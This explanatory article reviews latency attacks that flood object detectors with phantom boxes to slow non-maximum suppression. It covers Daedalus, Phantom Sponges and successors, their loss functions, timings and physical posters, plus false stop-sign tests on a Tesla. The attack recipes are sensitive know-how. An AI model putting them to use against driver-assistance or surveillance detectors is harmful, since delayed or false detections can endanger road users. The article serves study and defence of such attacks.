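# Phantom-detection flooding and latency attacks on non-maximum suppression

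## How a detector turns an image into boxes, and why extra boxes cost time

An object detector finds the objects in an image and marks each one with a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, drones and surveillance cameras run detectors on live video, where a correct result is of little use if it arrives too late. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then delete the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). The more boxes NMS receives, the longer it takes. In a phantom-flooding attack, the attacker delays the result by altering the image so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes for objects that are not there.

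Phantom flooding is one kind of latency attack, which aims to make a system answer late, whether or not the answer is wrong. *Daedalus* (2019) used false boxes to ruin a detector's answers, and *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) later used them to slow the detector down.

### From pixels to candidate boxes

Most of this research targets the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which output the positions and classes of all objects in a single pass through one neural network. Each frame goes through preprocessing, the network, a confidence filter, and non-maximum suppression (NMS), in that order. Every step except the network is ordinary software.

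Preprocessing resizes the frame to the size the network expects, commonly 640 by 640 pixels, and rescales the pixel values. The network then computes visual features at several resolutions, and its last part, the head, turns them into boxes. The head works on three grids laid over the image, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. For a 640 by 640 image, the grids have 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. The head uses the finer grids for smaller objects.

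In YOLOv5, the version that most of the attacks target, every cell holds three anchors. An anchor is a rectangle of preset shape that the network shifts and stretches to fit whatever it finds there. Each anchor gives one candidate box, so the total, as the supplement to *Phantom Sponges* sets it out, is

3 × (80² + 40² + 20²) = 3 × 8,400 = 25,200 candidate boxes.

Each candidate consists of four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain anything) and one score for each class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that makes 85 numbers. The detector produces all 25,200 candidates whatever the image shows, even for a picture of empty sky, where their scores are close to zero.

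Other YOLO versions produce different numbers of candidate boxes. The original used a single 7 by 7 grid with two boxes per cell, according to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023), for a total of 98. YOLOv3 has three anchors per cell on grids of 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, which produces 10,647 boxes. YOLOv8 dropped the anchors and predicts one box per cell. NVIDIA's *YOLOv8* page lists its output as 8,400 candidates of 84 numbers each, since this version has no separate objectness score. For the same grids, predicting one box per cell instead of three cuts the largest possible flood to a third.

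The version number alone does not settle the count, however. Ultralytics' guide to YOLO architectures explains that the company's main software package now ships YOLOv5 with the anchor-free head of YOLOv8, while the older standalone YOLOv5 code keeps the anchors. Two studies of "YOLOv5" may therefore concern detectors with 25,200 and 8,400 candidates. (The same company's YOLO26 is an NMS-free detector, trained to give one box per object.)

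The confidence filter then discards every candidate whose objectness is below the confidence threshold, followed by every remaining candidate whose objectness times best class score is below it. At the common threshold of 0.25, a candidate with objectness 0.6 and a "car" score of 0.9 is kept because its combined score is 0.54. A candidate with objectness 0.4 and a best class score of 0.5 passes the first check but fails the second, with a combined score of 0.20.

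On an ordinary image, this filter removes nearly all the candidates. *YOLO -- You only look 10647 times* (2022), which visualises the output of YOLOv4, found that at most four output cells, and usually only one or two, detect any one object with high confidence. Shapira and colleagues counted an average of about 80 surviving candidates per image in a set of driving photographs, or 0.3% of the 25,200. The later steps are fast because so few candidates survive, but the network's design does not guarantee that the number will be small.

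### Non-maximum suppression by hand

The survivors still contain duplicates. Detectors of this kind learn from examples in which several candidates may match the same object, so a single car typically comes with a small stack of boxes. To decide whether two boxes are duplicates, NMS uses their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = shared area / (area of A + area of B − shared area).

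It is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical boxes. The standard greedy procedure is short:

1. Sort the boxes by score, highest first.
2. Move the top box to the output.
3. Compute its IoU with every box still in the list, and delete those above the IoU threshold.
4. If any boxes remain, go back to step 2.

Here are five invented boxes, all of class "car", with coordinates in pixels.

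| Box | Left, top, right, bottom | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 200, 200 | 10,000 | 0.90 |
| B | 110, 100, 210, 200 | 10,000 | 0.80 |
| C | 150, 100, 250, 200 | 10,000 | 0.70 |
| D | 400, 120, 480, 200 | 6,400 | 0.60 |
| E | 410, 120, 490, 200 | 6,400 | 0.50 |

With an IoU threshold of 0.45, NMS outputs box A and compares it with the other four. A and B share 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82 and NMS removes B. A and C share 5,000 out of 15,000, an IoU of 0.33, so C stays. D and E do not overlap A, so they stay too. C now has the highest remaining score, so NMS outputs it, compares it with D and E, and finds no overlap. It then outputs D and removes E, because they share 5,600 out of 7,200 pixels (0.78). The output is A, C and D, after 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. This is correct if C was a second car half hidden behind the first, but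 if C was a poor third guess at the first car, the detector now reports one car too many. No single threshold avoids both removing real objects and keeping duplicates in every scene.

(Some papers print the deletion rule backwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, write that boxes above the threshold "are preserved", although the algorithm they print deletes them. The documentation of PyTorch's *nms* function, a widely used implementation, has it the right way round.)

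### Counting the comparisons

Now shrink each of the five boxes to 8 by 8 pixels around its own centre. No two of them touch any more, so NMS deletes nothing. Every box becomes the top box once, and the comparisons number 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. For n boxes of which none suppresses another, the sum is

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2,

one comparison for every pair. Doubling the boxes roughly quadruples the work. Shapira and colleagues call this worst case "factorial", which is a mistake: the comparisons of successive rounds add up, they do not multiply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, and Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, both treat the growth as quadratic.

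| Boxes entering NMS | Number | Pairs, n(n − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean driving image, YOLOv5 | 80 | 3,160 |
| Every candidate of YOLOv8 | 8,400 | 35,275,800 |
| Every candidate of YOLOv3 | 10,647 | 56,673,981 |
| Heavily flooded image, YOLOv5 | 19,000 | 180,490,500 |
| Every candidate of YOLOv5 | 25,200 | 317,507,400 |

The flooded image has about 240 times as many boxes as the clean one and about 57,000 times as many pairs. Running time grows far less, because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once and fixed overheads take up most of the time while the list is short. In the timing model that Chen and colleagues measured, running time is flat at first and grows quadratically only beyond a certain number of boxes.

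How much overlap between boxes affects running time depends on the implementation. The greedy procedure above makes fewer comparisons when it deletes boxes early, so five identical boxes would need only four. Software for graphics processors often computes a table of IoU values for all pairs of boxes before deleting any. For n boxes, Chen and colleagues state in their supplement that this variant takes time proportional to n for filtering, n log n for sorting, and n² for both computing the table and pruning. Its running time therefore depends much more on how many boxes enter than on how many survive, and an attacker gains less from keeping the phantom boxes apart.

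A box for a car should not remove a box for a pedestrian, so the simplest version of NMS runs separately for each class. If 19,000 boxes are spread evenly over 80 classes, only about 2.2 million pairs remain, so a flood against this version works best when all the phantoms belong to one class. A common and convenient shortcut runs NMS once for all classes together, after shifting the boxes of each class by a different large offset (7,680 pixels per class in the current Ultralytics code) so that boxes of different classes cannot overlap. This brings back the full 180 million pairs, whatever the classes of the phantoms.

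### Why the network keeps its pace and NMS does not

For a given image size, a YOLO network performs the same number of multiplications and additions whatever the image shows. Shapira and colleagues tried to slow the network itself using the earlier "sponge examples" of Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, which are inputs that activate as many artificial neurons as possible so that hardware designed to skip zeros has fewer to skip. The attempt failed because most activations in YOLO are already nonzero on ordinary images, so skipping zeros saves little work to begin with.

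They ran YOLOv5 on 500 frames from each of 15 driving clips, with and without their attack. A clean frame took 24.7 milliseconds on average, including 3 for NMS. An attacked frame took 62.2 milliseconds, including 40.5 for NMS. The rest of the processing took 21.7 milliseconds in both cases, so the entire delay came from NMS, the step that removes duplicate boxes.

Settings also affect how long NMS takes, even without an attacker. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) timed the core NMS routine for YOLOv8 on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 cut the routine's time from 2.36 to 1.06 milliseconds and lowered accuracy on the COCO benchmark from 52.9 to 51.2. They also point out that published YOLO speeds typically leave out NMS. A buyer comparing those speeds is therefore using figures that exclude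 the step phantom flooding slows down.

The number of candidates visibly affects speed on real hardware. In the supplement to *Can't Slow Me Down*, the Overload attack slowed the small YOLOv5 model from 19.2 to 87.7 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. On the same device, the small YOLOv8 model slowed from 18.2 to 21.7 milliseconds. YOLOv5's larger slowdown is consistent with its having nine times as many possible pairs of candidates, but the models also differ in other ways, so the candidate count may not explain the whole gap.

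### Wrong answers, late answers and deadlines

Security researchers separate attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes an integrity violation as interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. An example is a sticker that makes a detector classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An availability breakdown denies users "timely and reliable access" to the service. Latency attacks target availability, but unlike the familiar denial-of-service attack, they don't need to flood a server with requests. Gu and colleagues stress that one input of normal size and format is enough because the extra work arises inside the system, so filters that count requests or measure their size don't detect the attack.

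Phantom flooding usually causes a conspicuous integrity failure as well as a delay, because the detector reports many of the phantoms as objects. Other latency attacks may leave the output unchanged, and a monitor that checks only accuracy will miss those. Shapira and colleagues emphasise that their attack can preserve the detection of real objects, which is a narrower property than leaving the output unchanged. The attack can therefore pass a test that checks only whether known cars are still detected, but counting the detections would reveal thousands of extra ones.

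Whether a delay does harm depends on the deadline, the time by which a frame's result must be ready. Wang and colleagues use a simple deadline, the interval between frames, which is 33.3 milliseconds at 30 frames a second and 16.6 at 60. NMS must finish in the time left after the network runs. Gu and colleagues add two measures from the study of real-time systems: slack, the time left before the deadline when a job finishes, and tardiness, the time by which a job misses it. In the video experiment above, a clean frame at 30 frames a second would have had 8.6 milliseconds of slack, and an attacked frame 28.9 milliseconds of tardiness. At 60 frames a second, the same computer would have missed the deadline even on clean frames. A slowdown factor therefore means little without the deadline and the hardware. In a vehicle, a tracker must then link the detections from frame to frame, which also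 takes time.

### What the attacker controls and knows

A perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, computed to mislead a model. The attacker usually keeps its overall size within a limit, written ε, so that it is hard to see. Raising ε makes the attack stronger but more visible. Some perturbations work on only one image. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern, computed in advance, that works when added to any frame. Attacks on live video need this kind because there is no time to compute a new pattern for each frame. Both kinds require the attacker to alter the image data or introduce the same pattern through the camera lens.

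A patch is confined to a limited region, but the attacker can change that region as much as they like, so the patch can be made as a physical object. Researchers have put patches on road signs, T-shirts and cardboard plates, and have stuck translucent ones onto camera lenses. These patches have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, which don't affect a perturbation added to a stored file.

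Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the target model and its gradients, which measure how each score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the results, and may instead build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. NIST describes energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access, but the main attacks on NMS, Phantom Sponges and Overload, both use gradients. Chen and colleagues concede that their white-box setting seems impractical, but defend it as a way to find weaknesses that more robust designs can then remove. White-box access is more plausible when a product runs a public YOLOv5 model unchanged, since anyone can download the same file.

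Even an attacker with full access cannot compute a gradient for running time, which varies with scheduling and memory as well as with the image. Phantom Sponges and Overload therefore raise the confidence scores of the thousands of candidates that the filter would normally discard, and the delay depends on how many pass.

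## Daedalus, and how flooding differs from planting one false object

Derui Wang, Chaoran Li and colleagues posted *Daedalus* in February 2019, and *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* published it in 2021. Earlier attacks on detectors made objects vanish, appear or change class. Daedalus was the first to target NMS. It makes the detector report so many false boxes that the team compared the result to a maze and named the attack accordingly.

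### Shrinking boxes until they no longer overlap

To reach the output, a phantom box needs a score high enough to pass the confidence filter and little overlap with its neighbours. The team tried three objectives, all of which push each box's score (objectness times best class score) towards 1. They differ in how they reduce overlap. The simplest minimises the average, over all boxes of the chosen classes, of

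(score − 1)² + (box area / image area)².

The attack minimises this quantity together with the size of the change to the image. The team set the attack's strength by how far the objective had to fall from its starting value, so a strength of 70% requires a 70% fall. They compared the objectives on ten images:

| What the objective does besides raising scores | Time per image | Success at 50% strength | At 70% | At 90% |
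|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the IoU of every pair of boxes | 2,376 s | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Shrinks boxes and moves their centres apart | 1,549 s | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Only shrinks boxes | 1,337 s | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The objective that needed the least computation also worked best. Working with every pair of YOLOv3's candidates takes a lot of computation and is largely unnecessary. The detector keeps the centre of each box inside its own grid cell, so the centres are already spread over the image, and most boxes separate once they are small enough.

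Even so, the fastest version took 22 minutes per image and its result worked only on that image, so an attacker could not compute one for each frame of live video.

### What happened to the detectors

The main tests used YOLOv3 on COCO photographs. One version of the attack could change every pixel slightly, and another was designed to change as few pixels as possible. The second version still changed most of them, because any grid cell it left alone kept producing normal detections.

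Daedalus measured the false-positive rate, the share of output boxes that are wrong, and mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors. Even the weakest attacks gave a false-positive rate of at least 90%, and the strongest reached 99.9%. The mAP fell from between 45% and 59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero at attack strengths above 20%. Varying the IoU threshold of NMS between 0.5 and 0.95 made little difference. YOLOv3 output 812 boxes in total on 100 clean images and 286,469, or nearly 2,900 per image, on the attacked versions.

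The paper calls the change to the image imperceptible, which fits the weaker attacks better than the strong ones. In the version that could alter every pixel, average distortion rose nineteenfold as attack strength increased from 30% to 70%.

Daedalus also worked against soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, because soft-NMS doesn't lower the scores of boxes that don't overlap.

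To attack a detector whose details are unknown, the team relied on developers' reuse of popular models. Of 1,696 detection projects on GitHub, 1,561 used one of seven models, and many loaded the same downloadable weights. The team then optimised single images against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together, which account for 55% of the projects, and these images disrupted all three models. This does not show that the attack works on a detector left out of the optimisation, and the team concede that attacks without any knowledge of the target remain difficult. In a later retest called EVADE, summarised by Gu and colleagues, Daedalus did not carry over between YOLO versions or model sizes.

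Two defences did poorly. Discarding small boxes barely changed either measure, and passing the image through a network trained to remove the perturbation left the false-positive rate above 60%. But we can't tell from either measure how many boxes remained. The false-positive rate is 90% whether there is one real box and nine false ones or 300 real boxes and 2,700 false ones. The small-box filter may therefore have removed many phantoms without restoring accuracy. Running time depends on the number of boxes, and *Daedalus* reports no timings for NMS.

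### The printed poster

The team also turned the perturbation into a poster. They filmed a scene and optimised a pattern to work across its frames under random changes in size, rotation and position, while favouring colours a printer can reproduce. They tested three poster sizes indoors. The largest worked at distances from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, up to 19.5 degrees to either side and 12 degrees up or down. The smallest worked only up to 1.2 metres.

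In the demonstration, a camera was meant to identify a laptop and a monitor being placed in a storeroom, and the posters added false objects to its results. One poster produced only phantom "cars". The test showed that the effect can still work when printed and viewed through a camera lens, but a range of under two metres is far too short for most uses on a road.

### Three aims that all produce phantom boxes

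An attacker may want phantom boxes in order to trigger a particular reaction, to ruin the detector's accuracy or to use up its time. Daedalus was built to ruin accuracy. The aims call for different attacks:

| | Trigger a reaction | Ruin accuracy | Cost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | The score of one class in one place | High scores and little overlap, for many boxes | The number of candidates above the confidence threshold |
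| Must boxes survive NMS? | Yes, one must | Yes, as many as possible | No, they only have to enter it |
| Does position matter? | Yes, it helps decide the reaction | Only to keep boxes apart | Little, unless real objects must stay detectable |
| Does class matter? | Yes | Only if the attacker wants a certain kind of error | Mainly when NMS treats each class separately |
| Measure of success | The reaction, or the share of frames showing the object | False-positive rate and mAP | Candidates entering NMS and running time |
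| What a monitor would see | One extra object and normal timing | Far too many detections | Many candidates and slow NMS, usually with many detections |

Daedalus pushes confidence scores towards 1, so its phantoms look like confident detections. A latency attack only needs each candidate to pass the confidence threshold, because a higher score adds no further delay. The objective in *Phantom Sponges* therefore stops rewarding a higher score once a candidate has passed.

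Accuracy scores cannot distinguish attacks meant to reduce accuracy from attacks meant to slow the detector. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Daedalus produced about 1,500 objects per image and their own latency attack, Overload, produced about 20,000. Mean average precision was below 0.001 for both. They caution against reading too much into the comparison, because the attacks had different goals and perturbation limits. Still, judged by accuracy alone, the two attacks would seem equally severe, even though Overload gave NMS about 13 times as many boxes to process.

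### A false stop sign beside a flood

An appearing attack makes a detector report a nonexistent object. Chen and colleagues describe their latency attack as a variant of it "in spirit", but with a fundamentally different purpose. They explain that an appearing attack adds an object of a chosen type to provoke an unexpected decision, while a latency attack creates so many objects that the detector cannot process them in time.

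An attacker who plants one false object chooses it to trigger a particular reaction. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of false road signs hidden in printed advertisements, lists the results an attacker might want, the reaction that would cause each one and the phantom that would trigger that reaction. To cause a traffic collision, the reaction might be sudden braking and the phantom a stop sign.

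Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested this on a Tesla Model X in *Demo* (2021). They inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television beside a second car, on a road on their university campus. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The sign was a flat image, so the camera and depth sensors gave conflicting readings, but the car treated it as real. The same group's *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) reports that an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road also made a Tesla brake.

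In these tests the phantom was a recognisable picture of the object. An attacker can also optimise a pattern that means nothing to a person. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a sticker designed to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign. The optimisation first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, and then the probability that the object is a stop sign. With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

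The team called these results preliminary and noted that a real vehicle would normally act on a majority of predictions, not on a few frames. Gu and colleagues cite research suggesting that an attack on detection may have to succeed more than 98% of the time to change a tracker's output. In the Tesla test, half a second was enough to fool one commercial system, although that test used a plain picture of a sign instead of an abstract sticker.

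Unlike a flood, a single false stop sign adds little work for NMS. If the clean frame gives 80 candidates and the sign adds five more, an NMS routine that compares every pair makes 3,570 comparisons instead of 3,160, which would cause no noticeable delay. NMS removes the duplicates and leaves one stop sign with a plausible size and position. The attack succeeds if that box survives and the car brakes.

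A flood of 19,000 candidate boxes raises the number of pairs to about 180 million. None of the boxes has to resemble a stop sign or appear beside the road. NMS may delete most of them, but only after it has done the extra work.

The two attacks call for different monitors. An alarm on the number of detections or the running time of NMS could catch the flood but would miss the sign. To catch the sign, a monitor has to check whether the object is real. An earlier paper on Tesla and Mobileye systems, also called *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), proposes a model that examines an object's context, surface and reflected light. The model separated phantoms from real objects with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) looks for objects that are inconsistent with the rest of the scene. The appearing attack that Chen and colleagues use for comparison was designed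 to evade this kind of check. These checks are also poorly suited to a flood, because examining thousands of boxes one by one would add to the delay.

### Why a flood can have both effects

Many of the phantoms in a latency attack survive NMS, although the attack does not need them to. When Chen and colleagues attacked the small YOLOv5 model, 24,000 candidates entered NMS for the image with the median running time, and 2,250 boxes remained. Among the clean images, the one with the median running time produced three boxes. The latency attack left about as many false detections as Daedalus, which is designed to produce them, did on YOLOv3.

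Later software treats the boxes that survive suppression as objects. Chen and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance system, which identifies risky objects and predicts where each will go. Thousands of phantoms would give it more predictions to compute. A phantom "car" that happened to lie in the vehicle's path could also trigger braking, as a planted one would, even if the attacker had not planned it. The attacker has much less control over this outcome because the attack's objective rewards the number of boxes, not what any one of them makes the car do.

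Limiting the final number of detections changes the damage but does not eliminate it. Ultralytics' software keeps at most 300 by default, according to Gu and colleagues. Because NMS outputs boxes in order of score, phantoms with scores close to 1, such as those Daedalus aims for, could fill all 300 places and push out real objects. Phantoms that barely pass the threshold would rank below most clearly visible objects, which would stay in the output. In both cases, the limit applies after NMS has finished, so it does not prevent the delay in NMS.

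## Phantom Sponges: one perturbation that slows every frame

Daedalus needed 22 minutes of computation per image, far too long for live video. *Phantom Sponges* instead computes a single universal perturbation in advance, and its attack aims to cause delay. The name comes from sponge examples, an earlier family of attacks that worked best on language models.

### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for inputs that make a neural network use much more time or energy than other inputs of the same size. They exploited two sources of extra work.

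One is sequence length. A translation system splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its output one token at a time. The word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but with one typing error it becomes seven. More input tokens make each step require more computation, and a longer output needs more steps.

The other is activation density. Many networks use ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero, and some specialised chips save work by skipping the zeros. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces this saving.

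The team found many of their inputs with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the inputs that take the most time or energy, recombines them and repeats. It can work from those measurements alone, so the attacker doesn't need gradients. Some language models took more than 20 times as long and used about 30 times as much energy. The team raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds with only 50 characters of text.

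Image classifiers were much harder to slow down. They usually resize every picture to a fixed size, so the attacker can change only the density of activations. Energy use rose by 1% to 3% on a simulated chip that skips zeros, and the differences were too small to observe reliably on a graphics processor.

This approach has even less room to slow YOLO, because most of YOLO's activations are already nonzero. YOLOv5 uses the SiLU function, which outputs small negative numbers in many places where ReLU would output zero. Gu and colleagues add that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros anyway. Shapira and colleagues therefore turned to NMS, whose workload depends on the image, much as a translation model's workload depends on the length of its output.

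### A loss with three parts

The attack minimises a loss, a number that falls as the perturbation comes closer to meeting the attacker's goals. Minimising the loss's three parts raises the number of candidates, shrinks their boxes and preserves the original detections.

Let T be the confidence threshold, 0.25 in the experiments, and let a candidate's score be its objectness times its score for one target class, usually "car". The first part is

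L_count = (1 / number of all candidates) × sum of (T − score),

where the sum covers only the candidates that the confidence filter discards. A candidate with a score of 0.05 adds 0.20 to the sum, one at 0.24 adds 0.01, and one that passes the filter adds nothing.

The second part is

L_area = average of (width × height) over the candidates that pass,

with width and height measured as fractions of the image. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer of them in each round. They also leave more room for other phantoms. In the worst case, 19,200 candidates require about 184 million comparisons, a quadratic count, not the "factorial" one the paper gives.

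The third part protects the original detections:

L_keep = average of (1 − best IoU) over the objects detected in the clean image.

Here the best IoU is the largest overlap between an object's original box and any box in the final output for the attacked image. If every original box is still there, L_keep is zero. The attacker doesn't need labelled photographs, because the detector's output on the clean image serves as the reference. The formula compares only positions, so it doesn't penalise a changed class or thousands of extra boxes.

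The complete loss, averaged over the training images, is

λ₁ × L_count + λ₂ × L_area + λ₃ × L_keep.

The three weights, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, balance the goals. The team always set λ₃ = 1 − λ₁, so more weight on adding candidates meant less on preserving objects.

Phantom Sponges minimises the loss with projected gradient descent. Each step adds the current pattern to training images, computes how each pixel affects the loss and adjusts the pattern slightly. If the pattern then exceeds the size limit ε, the step scales it back. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a 640 by 640 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 30 allows a typical change of about 2.7% of the full range per colour value, and ε = 70 allows about 6.3%.

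### The price of delay in lost detections

The team attacked YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5. They took 2,000 images from each of three datasets: Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD, driving scenes), the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (street views) and PASCAL VOC (general images). For each dataset, they computed the perturbation on 1,500 images and tested it on the other 500. A fourth dataset, LISA, supplied driving videos. They averaged each image's timing over 30 runs, mostly on an NVIDIA Quadro T1000, a modest graphics processor.

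These are some of the results for YOLOv5s on BDD. Recall is the share of objects detected in the clean image that the detector still finds under attack.

| Image | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Whole frame | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 2.2 ms | 24.0 ms | 100% |
| Random noise, ε = 30 | 60 | 2.2 ms | 24.0 ms | 53.7% |
| Random noise, ε = 70 | 20 | 2.1 ms | 23.9 ms | 15% |
| Attack, ε = 30, λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 20 | 7,200 | 8.6 ms | 30.4 ms | 80.3% |
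| Attack, ε = 30, λ₁ = 0.6, λ₂ = 10 | 9,000 | 13.0 ms | 34.8 ms | 77% |
| Attack, ε = 70, λ₁ = 0.7, λ₂ = 10 | 13,800 | 20.3 ms | 42.1 ms | 56% |
| Attack, ε = 70, λ₁ = 0.8, λ₂ = 10 | 16,000 | 25.8 ms | 47.6 ms | 45.3% |
| Attack, ε = 70, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 10 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 58.9 ms | 18% |

The paper's introduction highlights the setting with 77% recall, which increases the time per frame by 45% "without compromising the detection capabilities". That description is generous, since the detector loses nearly one object in four. At 30 frames a second, this setting misses the 33.3-millisecond deadline by 1.5 milliseconds, while the gentler setting above it meets it. The strongest setting misses the deadline by more than 25 milliseconds, but the detector then finds fewer than one in five of the original objects.

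Part of the loss of recall comes from disturbing the image. Random noise creates no flood of phantom detections, yet at ε = 70 it hides 85% of the objects, slightly more than the strongest attack does. But at ε = 30, an attack optimised without regard to recall hides 64% of the objects, compared with 46% for random noise, so the optimised pattern does extra damage at that size.

When the loss includes L_keep, the perturbation adds phantoms near the edges of the image and leaves the centre alone. In driving scenes the edges mostly show sky, road or pavement, so there are fewer real objects to disturb. This is why the attack preserves objects better on driving images than on general photographs. The same setting gave 9,000 candidates and 77% recall on BDD and 8,700 and 78% on Mapillary, but only 3,000 and 72% on PASCAL VOC, where objects can appear anywhere.

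The weight on box area affects running time less than the paper's theory suggests. At ε = 70 and λ₁ = 1, NMS took 34.7 milliseconds on 18,800 candidates with no weight on area and 35.8 with the highest weight. At ε = 30, the same change raised NMS time from 17.1 to 19.9 milliseconds for almost equal numbers of candidates. A small effect is expected, since a graphics processor compares most pairs of boxes anyway.

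The area term also helps the optimisation avoid a blank pattern, which it returned with λ₁ = 0.6 and no weight on area. L_keep is already zero for a blank pattern, its lowest possible value, so any change that hides an object raises L_keep. Giving weight to area probably helps because thousands of tiny phantoms pull the average box size far below that of the real objects, so adding them lowers the area term even if a few real objects disappear.

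The choice of target class made little difference, since patterns aimed at cars, people and bicycles all sent about 19,000 candidates to NMS. Without a target class, the phantoms were mainly people and chairs, and a version of NMS that handles each class separately ran much faster than when all the phantoms were cars.

### Video and other detectors

The video test described earlier used the strongest BDD pattern on the LISA clips. Running time rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds per frame, cutting the rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. The paper reports a "251% increase" in running time, but the attacked video took about 2.5 times as long as the clean one, an increase of about 150%.

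The pattern thus worked on a dataset it had not been computed on, but that result may not hold more widely. In EVADE, a later retest, Gu and colleagues report that universal patterns of this kind failed even when moved between two automotive datasets.

The attack did not transfer to other detectors even in the original study. The strongest pattern for YOLOv5s sent 19,200 candidates to NMS on that model, but only 10 on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, where NMS took no longer than on clean images. Recall on those two models still fell to 10% and 5%. On them, the pattern acted much like random noise of the same size.

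To remedy this, Phantom Sponges trained one pattern against several models, choosing one of them at random for each step. A pattern trained on all three models raised NMS time to between 16.6 and 23.2 milliseconds on each. On YOLOv5s, NMS took 20.2 milliseconds with this pattern, compared with 37.1 with a pattern trained on that model alone. In a gentler setting, the three-model pattern preserved between 74% and 82% of objects, but NMS took only 6.9 to 8.5 milliseconds.

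The team conclude that an attacker need not know which version the target uses. The results support this only when the target is among the models used in training. A pattern trained on YOLOv5s and YOLOv4 had no effect on NMS time in YOLOv3. (The captions in *Phantom Sponges* wrongly list this pair as YOLOv4 and YOLOv3, but the text of the supplement gives the right one.)

Shapira and colleagues argue that time limits and caps on candidates could themselves help the attacker. They hoped that later work would hide the phantoms from the final output, removing the most obvious sign of the attack, and would move the pattern onto a translucent patch on the camera lens. The two successors below instead sought a better balance between delay and recall.

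### A different overlap loss

*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) replaced the area term with the average IoU over all pairs of candidate boxes, which penalises overlap directly rather than only through box size. *Daedalus* had tried a similar pairwise objective and found it the slowest and least successful of three. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of memory, since 12,000 candidates produce a table of 144 million values. Whenever the table did not fit in memory, the program used the original area term instead. *Beyond PhantomSponges* doesn't report how often this happened, so the original term may have contributed to some of the results for the new one.

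The team tested four sizes of YOLOv5 on BDD images. For the small model at ε = 70, where a clean image needed 0.8 milliseconds of NMS, the two versions compare as follows:

| Weights | Original loss: NMS time, recall | Pairwise loss: NMS time, recall |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 0.6, λ₂ = 10 | 2.8 ms, 52.2% | 2.1 ms, 65.6% |
| λ₁ = 0.6, λ₂ = 20 | 0.8 ms, 98.8% | 5.2 ms, 54.1% |
| λ₁ = 0.7, λ₂ = 10 | 7.5 ms, 40.3% | 6.6 ms, 51.2% |
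| λ₁ = 0.7, λ₂ = 20 | 5.8 ms, 31.7% | 7.2 ms, 51.1% |

The paper's headline 550% increase in NMS time is the rise from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds in the second row. Its list of contributions describes the new attack as up to 550% "more effective than the original", but in this row the original had produced an almost blank pattern. The original's best result on this model was 7.5 milliseconds, a longer NMS time than any the new loss achieved there. In the second row, total time per frame rose by about half, from 9.5 to 14.2 milliseconds.

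The improvement in recall is more convincing. In the three rows where both versions worked, the new loss raised recall by 11 to 19 percentage points. The large model showed a similar gain. At ε = 30, λ₁ = 0.6 and λ₂ = 10, the new loss raised recall from 41.6% to 54% and increased the number of candidates from 10,365 to 11,231.

Larger models were more vulnerable, contrary to the team's expectations. Under the original attack with those same weights, the smallest model produced 3,489 candidates and kept 76% of its objects, while the large one produced three times as many and kept 41.6%. The team suggest that larger models pick up finer details, including those in the perturbation.

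The exact figures may not be reliable. With the same published weights on YOLOv5s, *Phantom Sponges* reported 9,000 candidates and 77% recall, while Schoof and colleagues obtained 5,850 and 61.8%. Two blocks of results for the medium model are also identical to blocks for the small and large models, which looks like a copying error.

### Resizing the image as a defence

The same study proposed a simple defence that stretches or squeezes each image vertically by a random amount before it reaches the detector. The team tried four scaling ranges and reported the greatest benefit, a 90.18% reduction in NMS time, for the large model under the pairwise attack at ε = 70, λ₁ = 0.7 and λ₂ = 10.

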